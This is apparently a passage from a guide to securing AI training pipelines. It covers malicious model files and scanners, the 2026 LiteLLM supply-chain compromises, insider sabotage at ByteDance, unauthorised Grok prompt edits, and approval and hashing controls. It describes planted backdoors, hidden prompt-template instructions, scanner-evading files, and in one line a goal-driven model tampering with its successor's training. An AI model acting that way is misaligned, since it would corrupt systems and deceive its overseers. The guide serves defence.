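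For the example team, the second person might be a colleague who does not work on the model. The engineer who prepares the data records how many examples each script added, changed or removed. The colleague reruns the scripts on the original delivery, checks that the result has the same hash and reads a sample of the differences. If the hashes do not match, training does not start until the two have found the cause.

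## Checking downloaded models and software before use

Data filters do nothing about the models and software that a developer downloads, and either can do harm before training begins.

A downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways. Its files may run harmful code when opened, which puts the machine and every password on it at risk. Or the files may be safe to open, but the weights may carry planted behaviour, such as a backdoor. File scanners look for harmful code and cannot find planted behaviour, so a clean scan reported on a download page gives no information about how the model will behave. Finding planted behaviour requires testing the model itself.

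### File formats that can run code

Many models made with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and one kind of instruction calls a Python function with arguments taken from the file. These calls normally rebuild arrays of weights, but an attacker can add one that starts a command shell. The file can still load the weights as usual, so that the user notices nothing. Python's documentation warns against opening pickle files from untrusted sources.

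Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models, developed the safetensors format to avoid this problem. A safetensors file begins with a text header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is numbers, which the reading program copies into memory. The format has no instruction for calling a function. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the reading program, but this risk is much smaller.

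Some formats fall between the two. A .keras file describes a model's layers, and the Keras library builds whatever components the description names. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a way to abuse this step to run any code, even with Keras's safe mode on. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* reports that Hugging Face added a scanning rule for the attack, but other scanners on the site still missed examples weeks later.

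When a developer shares only a model's weights, users still have to trust whoever supplies the architecture and supporting code. A Hugging Face repository may include Python files that define an unusual architecture, and the loading library will run them if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Loading a repository this way can therefore run untrusted code even if the weights are stored in safetensors.

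Configuration files and prompt templates also need checking, even when they contain no code. A prompt template wraps each user's message in the markers and standing instructions that the model expects. Someone who edits a coding assistant's template could add an instruction to recommend a particular package, and users would never see it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes a related attack, tested on fifteen text and image models. The attack left the weights unchanged and altered only a configuration file and the script that passes text to and from the model. The script changed the model's answers when the script contained a hidden marker and the configuration file held a matching value, so the attack was hard to spot by examining either file alone. This was a demonstration, and an attacker would have to persuade a developer to adopt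 both files. But a hash of the weights would not reveal the change, so developers need to record a hash for every file in the folder.

### How well scanners and run-time observation work

A static scanner examines a file without loading it. ModelScan, from Protect AI, searches for known dangerous patterns, and Fickling, from Trail of Bits, checks the functions a pickle file calls against a list of trusted ones. Restricted loaders load the file but block operations that are not on an approved list. PyTorch's weights-only setting does this, and a research tool called PickleBall creates a separate list for each library that produces models.

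Run-time observation means opening the file on a test machine and watching what happens. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* introduces a tool for this, RE-MOAT, which builds on the observation that loading a model normally involves very few kinds of activity. The tool marks the start and end of loading, intercepts every request the program makes to the operating system in between, and compares each one with a list of expected actions. Expected actions include reading the model file, but not opening a network connection or writing to the file that controls remote logins. The researchers built the lists, which have 4 to 21 entries each, from 600 models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face.

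The researchers compared six tools on 334 pickle-based models that earlier work had collected. They relabelled 21 of the 80 malicious files as harmless, mostly because the only thing those files did was print a message. The first figure in each cell uses their labels, and the figure in brackets uses the earlier ones:

| Tool | Method | Harmless files flagged or blocked | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
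| ModelScan | Searches for known patterns | 12.7% (6.3%) | 8.5% (8.8%) |
| Fickling | Checks functions against a trusted list | 42.5% (37.8%) | 0% (0%) |
| PyTorch weights-only | Blocks unapproved operations | 42.5% (37.8%) | 0% (0%) |
| PickleBall | Blocks operations by source library | 26.5% (20.5%) | 0% (0%) |
| ModelTracer | Watches for a few suspicious actions | 0.4% (0.4%) | 28.8% (47.5%) |
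| RE-MOAT | Watches for any unexpected action | 0% (0%) | 0% (26.2%) |

The relabelling, done by RE-MOAT's makers, matters most for their own tool. Their choice is reasonable if the aim is to protect a machine, since printing a message does no harm. But a developer deciding whether to accept a file may prefer the earlier labels, because a weights file has no good reason to print messages, and the message may have been someone's test of whether code would run. Even with the new labels, which favour RE-MOAT, catching all 59 malicious files only rules out a miss rate above about 5%, at 95% confidence. The older tools also had an advantage, because these malicious files had circulated long enough for scanner rules to cover them.

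To imitate new attacks, the researchers ran 31 exploits against vulnerable versions of the machine-learning libraries, without giving RE-MOAT any rules about the exploits. RE-MOAT detected all 31, including four that used a weakness in Keras that was not yet public.

For the largest test, the researchers collected 88,789 model files in the older PyTorch and Keras formats from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories updated in 2025. They left out the files that needed extra software to load, about 12%, and traced the remaining 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23 files, and the researchers inspected each one by hand and found that all were malicious. The payloads ranged from running system commands to opening a connection through which an attacker could control the machine.

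The researchers do not report checking the files that the tool passed, so the number of malicious files it missed is unknown. They also traced only the loading stage, so a file that waits until the model answers its first question would have gone undetected. RE-MOAT has no defence against a file that detects when it is being observed and does nothing malicious during that time. The researchers knew of no model file that did this, but malware for ordinary computers has done it for years.

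Only 23 of the 77,974 files were malicious, or about one in 3,400. If ModelScan wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless files, it would raise about 4,900 false alarms while catching around 21 malicious files. Staff who have to clear more than 200 harmless files for each malicious one will soon stop looking closely. A developer who accepts only safetensors files avoids most of this work. If a model exists only as a pickle file, the developer can convert it to safetensors on a disposable machine with no network connection, then delete the original.

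Attackers can get more people to download a malicious file by impersonating a well-known organization. In May 2026, a fake repository on Hugging Face was made to look like OpenAI's. Its download count was probably inflated, so it doesn't reliably show how many people were fooled. The inflated count would also have misled anyone who took popularity as a sign that the repository was genuine.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

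Software packages can run code by design, so no file format makes them safe. LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets programs send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. It often runs on systems that also hold keys for those services, cloud logins and database passwords. Attackers put malware into it twice in 2026.

The first attack began in another project, Trivy, a tool made by Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Thousands of projects run it automatically when they build a release. Trend Micro, a security company, points out that such scanners are valuable targets because they need to read almost everything in the environment where they run, including passwords. In late February, somebody exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's project on GitHub, a site for hosting code, and stole an access token. Trend Micro attributes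 the theft to an account called MegaGame10418, while SOCRadar, another security company, attributes it to an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw.

Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. According to SOCRadar, it did not replace them all at once, and a criminal group called TeamPCP later used the access that remained. On 19 March, the group published a malicious version of Trivy and changed 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub plug-in, as BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes. A tag is a label that anyone with control of the project can point at different code. Developers who requested an old version by its tag could therefore receive the malicious code instead.

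LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its build. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three weaknesses that turned this into a breach: the build did not specify a fixed version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent credentials for publishing releases. The poisoned scanner could read those credentials, and the attackers used them to upload their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages.

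LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and ran malware when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway code. Version 1.82.8, released 13 minutes later, added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware would run even if no program used LiteLLM. The malware in both versions collected cloud logins, database passwords, the SSH keys used to log in to remote machines, and tokens for Kubernetes, which manages groups of machines. It encrypted these and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* adds that the malware tried to spread to every machine in a Kubernetes group and leave the attackers a way back in.

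Accounts differ on how long the compromised LiteLLM package was online. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. BestHub's *LiteLLM Compromised in 46 Minutes* repeats a count by the company FutureSearch of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. lilMONSTER (2026), a small security firm summarising PyPI's report, says PyPI took two hours and 32 minutes to block the package. The firm also reports more than 119,000 downloads, but this includes downloads of Telnyx, a second package hit in the same campaign. Automated builds and repeat installations inflate download counts, so neither count shows the number of victims. Anyone checking old logs should use the longest window that LiteLLM gives, which ends at 16:00 UTC.

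The stolen data surfaced in August. The security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Some of those exposed may have installed LiteLLM only because another package required it. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed it as a direct dependency, and 88% of them allowed the malicious version to be installed. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a bundle of the program and the software it needs, were not affected because the image specified an exact version of each dependency.

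A mistake by the attackers revealed the malware. The startup file in version 1.82.8 launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file again and launched another. About 11,000 processes eventually used up the memory on a computer belonging to Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, who investigated the crash and reported the malware. Checking for matching releases in LiteLLM's public source code would have been a simpler way to expose both versions, since neither had one.

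### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. The German trade report *LiteLLM*, from IT-Administrator, describes signed images, a private repository for releases, and a rule that only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish. LiteLLM also replaced permanent publishing credentials with temporary ones.

The next attacker got in with a key that LiteLLM knew it had exposed. On 27 May, someone at the company put a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and flagged its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which quotes LiteLLM's analysis, says the attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days later. The platform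 held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, which gave the attacker control of all the account's repositories. The attacker then altered automated workflows to steal similar tokens from two engineers.

Early in the week of 21 October, LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that two engineers could release daily bug fixes. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The altered workflow took its source code from Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine repository, BerriAI/litellm. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0, so its signature was valid. The attacker also deleted the workflow logs, which slowed the investigation. Early press reports say the tokens came from log files, but LiteLLM has since warned that some of its first statements were wrong and directs readers to its 23 October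 analysis.

PyPI offered the malicious version from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The official Docker images, which had protected users in March, were also infected this time, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable", and they stayed up until 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the cloud-security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. The malware again ran whenever Python started. It looked for cloud logins and SSH keys, as well as saved browser passwords, the login files of AI coding tools such as Codex and Claude, and the database in which LiteLLM stores its users' keys for AI services.

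Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS logins gave access to. Wiz links this to a known type of crime in which thieves use AI services at the account owner's expense. When Martin reported on the attack on 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

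These thefts gave criminals access to AI developers' systems, but nobody has shown that either one led to an altered model. Tampering is still a risk, because a cloud login that lets someone run an AI service may also let them overwrite a checkpoint or dataset stored in the same account.

In both cases, the owner of the exposed credential knew about the exposure in time to act. Aqua Security had 18 days between its disclosure and the poisoned Trivy release, and LiteLLM had more than four months. A file deleted from a public repository stays in the repository's history and in any copies other people have made, so the owner should revoke the credential and then try to use it to confirm that it no longer works. If an intruder may hold several credentials, the owner should revoke them all at the same time, since one that still works may let the intruder read the replacements.

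### Taking in a model or package safely

The first step is to confirm the publisher. A developer should follow the link from the model maker's own website instead of searching the hosting site. They should then check the account name character by character, since a fake LiteLLM repository differed from the real one by a single hyphen. A download from a familiar site may still be unsafe, because intruders can break into the site itself, as they did with Hugging Face in July 2026.

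Next, the developer should fix the exact version of each download and record its hash. For Python software this means using a lock file, which lists every package the project installs, including those that other packages require. Pip, Python's standard installer, can then reject any file whose hash is not on the list. Version numbers alone give weaker protection, because one version on PyPI may consist of several files, and someone with a stolen publishing token could add another. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about software security, notes that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Models on Hugging Face, Docker images and GitHub plug-ins have long identifiers that each specify one exact copy, and developers should use these instead of tags such as "latest".

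An internal mirror is a store of approved copies of models and software that the developer controls. If training machines can install only from the mirror, a new release on PyPI cannot reach them until it has been approved and added. The mirror must not copy new releases automatically, or it will pass on any malware they contain. Few people should have permission to add files, because a poisoned file in the mirror would reach every machine.

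Waiting before installing a new release gives other people time to find malware in it. Willison thinks a delay of a few days is probably the best defence available, and after March LiteLLM announced plans to introduce one for its own dependencies. PyPI removed both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases within hours, so even a one-day wait would have kept them out, and a week allows for slower discoveries. Waiting would not have stopped Trivy's altered tags, which carried old version numbers, but fixed hashes would have. A week's wait also doesn't help against patient attackers. In 2024, malicious code in xz, a compression tool used on Linux, went unnoticed for about five weeks. Waiting also relies on somebody else installing or scanning the new version early and reporting what they find.

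New models and software should first run on an isolated machine or in an isolated container, with no passwords or network access. The LiteLLM malware would have had little to steal there and no way to send it out. Installing a package counts as running it, since both attacks used files that Python runs at startup. Any attempt to connect to the internet while a model loads is a reason to stop and investigate. Separation is also useful in permanent systems. For instance, a vulnerability scanner does not need to share an environment with publishing credentials, and LiteLLM's plans after March included separating the two.

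Developers who publish software or models also have users to protect. Their build system can request a new publishing key for each release, and the key expires soon afterwards, so a poisoned tool has no long-lived key to steal. Short-lived keys would have blocked the method attackers used in March. They did not help in October, because the attacker controlled the accounts that could make the pipeline publish.

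Installing less software also reduces the risk. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages for JavaScript and two for Python, including the official package of the French AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service and had never installed the package.

### The example team's downloads

For the example team, most of this is a day or two of work at the start of the project:

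1. The team reaches the model through its developer's website and downloads one exact version in safetensors format. It records a hash for every file, reads the configuration and prompt template, and leaves trust_remote_code switched off.
2. An engineer loads the model once in a container without network access or passwords, and checks that it tried nothing unusual.
3. The engineer writes a lock file for the training software, leaving out any release less than a week old. A colleague looks up each package that nobody on the team recognises.
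4. The team builds one container image from the lock file and starts every rented machine from that image, identified by its hash. The rented machines never contact PyPI.
5. Each rented machine gets a temporary login that can read the training data and write to one checkpoint folder. The keys for releasing the assistant stay elsewhere.

When another poisoned package is reported, the team can search its lock file and know within minutes whether it installed the bad version. Without a lock file, the team would have to search old build logs, as LiteLLM's users had to do in March with scripts that volunteers wrote.

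None of these steps would reveal a backdoor in the downloaded weights. If the developer published a poisoned model, the hashes would still match and the files would load normally.

### When a security fix cannot wait

Staying on an old version also carries risks. In March, LiteLLM told users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had a new release that it could vouch for. Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but LiteLLM later disclosed a flaw in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 that could let an attacker send commands to the database through the step that checks users' keys. Anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 and never updated was left exposed to that attack.

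Once a fix is published, attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, so users need to update before attackers exploit it. LiteLLM says AI agents now let attackers find the flaw almost immediately, and it plans to send its most serious fixes to organisations privately before publishing them. A rule that delays every update by a week would leave users exposed to a known flaw for that week.

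The decision depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw. The example team's training machines accept no outside connections, so fixing a flaw in how a package handles web requests can usually wait there. Customers can connect to the server that runs the coding assistant, so the same flaw there may need a fix within the day. Sometimes the team can switch off the affected feature, or take the service offline, until the waiting period ends.

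If it cannot, the team should shorten the wait but keep the other checks. Attackers can label a malicious release as an urgent fix, so an engineer should first find the security advisory somewhere other than the package's own page. The team should then take the smallest update that fixes the vulnerability, compare its code with the previous version and with the public source, and run it in isolation for an hour or two. A second person should approve the new hash before it goes into the lock file.

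## Limiting who can change data, code and weights

Requiring a second person to approve changes protects a pipeline only if nobody can make changes without that approval. On many systems, some people can bypass it, such as an engineer with administrator rights who edits a file directly on a training machine. A developer therefore has to find out who has this power before deciding which changes need approval.

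### Listing everyone who can make a change

The developer first lists the items to protect, which are the datasets, data filters, training code, checkpoints, system prompts and release settings. A system prompt is text that the developer places before every conversation to instruct the model. For each item, the developer then records every person, service and automated agent that can change it.

Cloud providers and code-hosting sites can export a list of most direct permissions, but indirect ones take more work to identify. Someone who can reset an account owner's password, or edit a program that runs under the owner's account, can act as that owner. LiteLLM's exposed master key was an indirect route, and it would not have appeared on a list of people allowed to publish releases.

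The developer can find these routes by asking who controls each account on the list, adding those accounts, and repeating the question until no new ones appear. Suppose three accounts can write to the checkpoint store. Two administrators can reset the passwords of those accounts, and eleven engineers can edit a build program that runs under one of the three. In total, 16 accounts can then change a checkpoint, directly or indirectly.

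Developers can usually take write access away from many of those who have it. Former staff and finished projects should lose their access at once. Anyone who has not used a permission for 90 days can lose it too, and ask for it again if they need it. Many people need to read a dataset but have no reason to change it, so read-only access is enough for them. Wide read access to system prompts is useful because more people can notice a strange instruction. After each round of cuts, somebody should log in with an ordinary account and try to overwrite a test file, since permission settings do not always work as their owner expects.

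AI agents that write code need their own accounts. An agent working under an engineer's login inherits all the engineer's permissions, and nobody can tell its actions from the engineer's in the logs. An agent may propose a change, but when a change requires a second person's approval, the agent's approval should not count, especially if the engineer who wants the change also instructs the agent. Banerjee and Aarne add a longer-term reason for these limits: a model with its own goals might tamper with its successor's training, and companies that automate AI research would give it many chances to do so.

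### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. According to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*, the company disputed much of the social media commentary on the case and denied that the incident had caused more than $10 million in damage by disrupting a system of thousands of graphics processors. It also said that its commercial services and large language models were unaffected, and that the intern worked in advertising technology and had no experience with its AI Lab.

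ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024). The company alleged that he tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

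The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim and the demand for a public apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese media group Phoenix. An earlier Phoenix report, *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), cites Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, as reporting that he also had to forfeit his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

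Tian admits to only small-scale interference. In a podcast interview that month, he said he had stopped or frozen another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days, using a program that GPT wrote for him. By his account, the other intern had used administrator rights to shut down colleagues' jobs, and the team's leader had not resolved their complaints.

字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese technology outlet, compares Tian Keyu's version with a document compiled from former colleagues' statements and records. The document describes sabotage of the image generator LlamaGen and the video generator Goku from March to July 2024. It accuses Tian of altering the PyTorch software installed on training machines and restoring the dates and ownership details of the files he had changed. Goku's training runs at first broke down every day or two, and later could barely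 run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching them around the clock.

Tian denies touching anyone else's experiments. The full judgment is not public, and no published court finding supports the colleagues' wider allegations. However, 凤凰网科技 checked the GitHub profiles of three named witnesses behind the document and found that all had worked as interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors of the Goku paper.

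The colleagues say they found the cause by chance. On 30 July, one of them noticed altered data-loading code on a single machine, and the machine's login records showed that only Tian and its owner had used it. Tian said he had been studying the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. The next day, another colleague found what looked like sabotage scripts in Tian's personal folder. The document also says he had attended the team's meetings about the faults, so he would have known what his colleagues planned to check.

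The login records led to a suspect but did not prevent the tampering. Which controls would have stopped it depends on whose account is right. If Tian's account is right, a job scheduler that let only a job's owner or a named operator stop that job would have blocked what he did. Narrower administrator rights would also have prevented the conduct he says provoked him, and automatic limits on each person's use of the processors might have prevented the quarrel.

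If the colleagues are right, the team needed machines that let researchers run jobs but not change the installed software. Reviewing code in the shared repository would not have caught the alleged edits, which bypassed the repository. The colleagues also say that Tian added noise to the weights of a text model that LlamaGen used. The LlamaGen researchers downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face and the fault disappeared, but nobody worked out why. Comparing the hashes of the two copies would have revealed any change. Banerjee and Aarne expect added noise to be easy to spot, but a team that notices a sudden fault may still blame hardware or an ordinary bug.

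### Separate accounts, temporary access and isolated machines

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single person controls all of it. One account might have permission to prepare data, another to run training and a third to publish releases. An intruder who steals the training account can then corrupt a run but cannot publish the result. This works only if different people hold the accounts, or if anyone who holds several must log in to each separately. Storing the passwords for all three accounts in one browser leaves little protection against a thief.

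Temporary credentials limit how long a stolen login remains useful. The owner proves their identity, ideally with a physical security key, and receives access that expires after an hour or at the end of a job. LiteLLM's exposed key still worked after 136 days, long after a one-hour credential would have expired. But an intruder who controls the owner's computer can request a new credential, and an insider can request one legitimately.

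With isolated training machines, most people don't need to log in. Researchers submit a job, and a service starts it on a clean machine from an approved software image, gives it read-only access to the data and lets it write to one new folder. After the job ends, the service wipes the machine. Each project's jobs run under a separate account, so one researcher cannot stop or alter another's. If an engineer must log in to investigate a fault, the team should treat that machine as altered and rebuild it before using it for a model the team intends to release.

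The service that starts the jobs then has the most powerful account in the system. Its code and settings need at least as much protection as the training code, because anyone who can change the approved image can affect every run.

### How much a second approval helps

Multi-party approval means that a change takes effect only after a second authorised person has agreed to it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for dataset changes, filter updates and the deployment of models. A simple calculation shows what it can do against stolen accounts. Suppose n accounts can make a change, and an attacker has a probability p of taking over each of them in a year. If one account is enough, the attacker's chance of success is

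P₁ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the attacker needs any two of the accounts, it is

P₂ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n · p · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p at 1%, an invented figure, the results are:

| Accounts with the power | One account is enough | Two accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |

Shortening the list from 20 accounts to five cuts the risk by nearly three-quarters when an attacker needs one account, and by about 94% when the attacker needs two. The formula holds only if the thefts are independent, and often they are not. LiteLLM's October attacker, for example, held two engineers' tokens and so could both start and approve the release. Approvals give more protection if each requires the approver to touch a physical key, which an attacker with only a copied token cannot do.

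Requiring a second person's approval protects against an insider only if that person reads the change. An approver who catches half of harmful changes has about a 94% chance of catching at least one in four attempts, so approval works better against repeated interference than against one well-chosen edit. Small changes with a plain explanation are easier to judge than a thousand altered lines.

The approval must also apply to the exact file that takes effect. If an engineer can edit the code after a colleague has approved it, the approval doesn't prevent tampering. For a release, Banerjee and Aarne want someone independent to verify that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. They also want a log of who approved the model, which tests it underwent and how it should behave.

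In another disputed part of the ByteDance case, reported by 字母榜, the former colleagues claim that a model Tian provided for internal testing was really PixArt, an open-source image generator, packaged as a binary file that an engineer then deployed. Tian had not responded to this claim when 凤凰网科技 reported it on 13 October. If the engineer had built the package from a recorded checkpoint, the team could have established at the time which model it was testing.

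### The changes to Grok's prompt

A system prompt is ordinary text, so changing one takes far less work than retraining a model, and the change can reach every user within minutes. In February 2025, users discovered that the system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

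A more visible change followed on 14 May 2025, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said in a public statement that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts and made an unauthorised modification directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The statement did not name the person.

xAI announced that it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Of these, only the enforced review could have stopped the change. Publishing prompts helps outsiders notice a change afterwards, provided that the published text matches what Grok is actually using, and a monitoring team can shorten the time that a bad prompt stays in place.

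xAI already had a review process in May, but somebody could get around it. It would be safer if the server accepted only prompts with two recorded approvals and no employee had a login that could edit the live prompt. xAI's statement listed the fixes it intended to make but gave no evidence that they worked.

### Executives, administrators and permanent storage

An approval rule has to bind the people who run the company and its computers. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as cases where concentrated power without accountability did great harm. If a chief executive can order an engineer to skip the second approval, the only safeguard is that engineer, who may fear losing their job. It is safer if the software has no option to skip the approval and at least one approver does not report to the person requesting the change. Staff also need a way to tell somebody outside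 that chain of command, such as a board member, if they are pressured to skip an approval.

Administrators pose a different problem because someone has to maintain the approval system. A change that makes later changes easier deserves more scrutiny than an ordinary edit, so changes to the system's rules should also need two approvals, the second from outside the administrators' team. LiteLLM relaxed its one-laptop rule for publishing in the same week that the attacker released the malicious version.

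Write-once storage protects data and checkpoints after approval. The owner sets a period during which the system blocks attempts to overwrite or delete a file, and on the strictest settings this applies even to administrators. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend keeping copies in different places, so that others survive if an intruder deletes one or closes the account that holds it. They recommend regularly recalculating the copies' hashes as well.

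This kind of storage does not prevent someone from saving a poisoned file. It also does not stop someone from telling the training program to load a different file, so the setting that selects the data or checkpoint needs approval as well. Permanent copies can also be expensive. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of the larger Olmo 3 takes about 64 gigabytes per checkpoint, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. Datasets that contain personal information may need a shorter retention period, because the developer may be legally required to delete some of it.

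### What developers have promised

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model. They included more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to approve access to model weights and tightening the procedures for changing systems. But in its safety policy at the time, Anthropic did not claim that these measures would stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who already had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request it.

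This announcement and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, deal mainly with theft. Some of the same controls help against tampering, but a rule about who may copy weights does not necessarily cover who may edit a filter or a system prompt. Both documents are the companies' own accounts. To verify them, an outside tester would need to try to change a dataset, a checkpoint and a live prompt from an ordinary employee's account without approval.

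Banerjee and Aarne urge frontier developers to strengthen their insider-threat programmes, which combine background checks, training and prompt removal of access when people leave. These programmes should also handle grievances. According to Tian, his team had an unresolved dispute over computing time before he interfered, and settling such disputes early may remove a motive for sabotage.

The threat of legal action is a weak substitute for these measures. Banerjee and Aarne believe that US courts have not yet ruled on whether the main American computer-crime law covers employees who use their legitimate access to corrupt a model. In its first ruling in the ByteDance case, the court awarded the company about a sixteenth of what it had sought.

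### What the controls cost

Each approval takes up the reviewer's time and makes the person who made the change wait. If a laboratory makes 200 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing uses more than 33 hours of staff time daily. Banerjee and Aarne see this loss of productivity as a main reason why companies do not adopt such controls, and call for research into versions that developers would find easier to use.

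Most research changes never reach a released model, so they do not all need the same controls. Researchers can work freely in an area that has no write access to approved data, filters or checkpoints. When a result looks useful, they submit the code and settings, and the isolated system rebuilds the model from approved inputs. This requires an extra training run, which is easy for a small fine-tune but may be infeasible for pre-training. The rules for a large run therefore have to apply from the start.

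If a training run fails while the only approver is asleep, waiting for approval may waste hours of expensive computing time. An emergency account can let one engineer make changes without approval, but its access should expire within a few hours. Using the account should alert several colleagues immediately and lead to a review the next working day. The team should treat any checkpoint saved after emergency access begins as unapproved until that review is complete.

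If getting a change approved takes too long, staff will routinely use the emergency account, which lets them make changes without advance approval. Suppose a team uses it for 30 of 100 changes in a month. A second person then checks only 70 of those changes in advance, and an insider can avoid the check by using the emergency account to make a harmful change. Adding approvers in other time zones may work better than telling engineers to be more careful.

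Dividing knowledge between teams also has drawbacks. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that one team could build the spam filter while another looks for hidden messages in data, so that no ordinary insider understands every defence. They warn that this lowers productivity, which may lead to worse filters, and concentrates power in the few people who see the whole system. Those people are the most valuable targets for a foreign intelligence service, and their colleagues may know too little to question them. A developer that divides knowledge this way should have at least two people who understand the complete pipeline and do not report to each other.

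### A minimum version for the example team

A team with one engineer on the model cannot divide its work among departments. It can still require a colleague's agreement at the points where a change would reach customers. Suppose the company has a founder who owns the cloud account, the engineer, a colleague from another project and a coding agent. They could divide the permissions like this:

| Item | Who may prepare a change | What must happen before it takes effect |
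|---|---|---|
| Purchased data and filters | Engineer | The colleague approves the new hashes |
| Training code and software image | Engineer or coding agent | The colleague reads and approves the change |
| Checkpoints | Training service only | The service saves each one as a new file that nobody can overwrite for 90 days |
| System prompt | Engineer or founder | The colleague approves the exact text |
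| Release | Engineer | The colleague checks that the file matches the tested checkpoint, then publishes it |
| Permissions and approval rules | Founder | The colleague approves the change |

The engineer has no publishing login, and the colleague has no access to the training machines. The founder keeps the password for the cloud owner account for emergencies, but logging in also requires a physical key, which the founder stores in a sealed envelope in the colleague's desk. If the founder has to use the account, the colleague will know, and the two write down what changed.

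Most code-hosting and cloud services include the settings for this, so it should take a few days to set up and perhaps an hour or two a week to run. It fails if the engineer and the colleague collude, or if the colleague approves changes without reading them. To check that the colleague is reading them, the founder can occasionally submit a harmless change with an obvious fault, such as a filter that accepts every example, and see whether the colleague rejects it.

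## Signing and recording every dataset, checkpoint and model

To enforce an approval later, a team needs to identify the exact bytes approved, verify who approved them, and detect any edits to the approval record. Hashes, digital signatures and append-only logs make this possible.

### Hashes and hash trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, gives 256 bits, written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A match is therefore very strong evidence that a file has not changed.

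A dataset usually has many files, and a hash tree, or Merkle tree, reduces them all to one value. Suppose the example team keeps its 50,000 examples in eight files of 6,250 each. Let H be the hash function and let ‖ mean joining two values end to end. The team computes:

- h1 = H(file 1), h2 = H(file 2), and so on up to h8
- h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4), h56 = H(h5 ‖ h6), h78 = H(h7 ‖ h8)
- h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34), h5678 = H(h56 ‖ h78)
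- root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If someone changes one byte of file 3, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the root. The other 11 hashes stay the same. The team can find the altered file by comparing the old and new trees from the top and following the branch that differs at each level.

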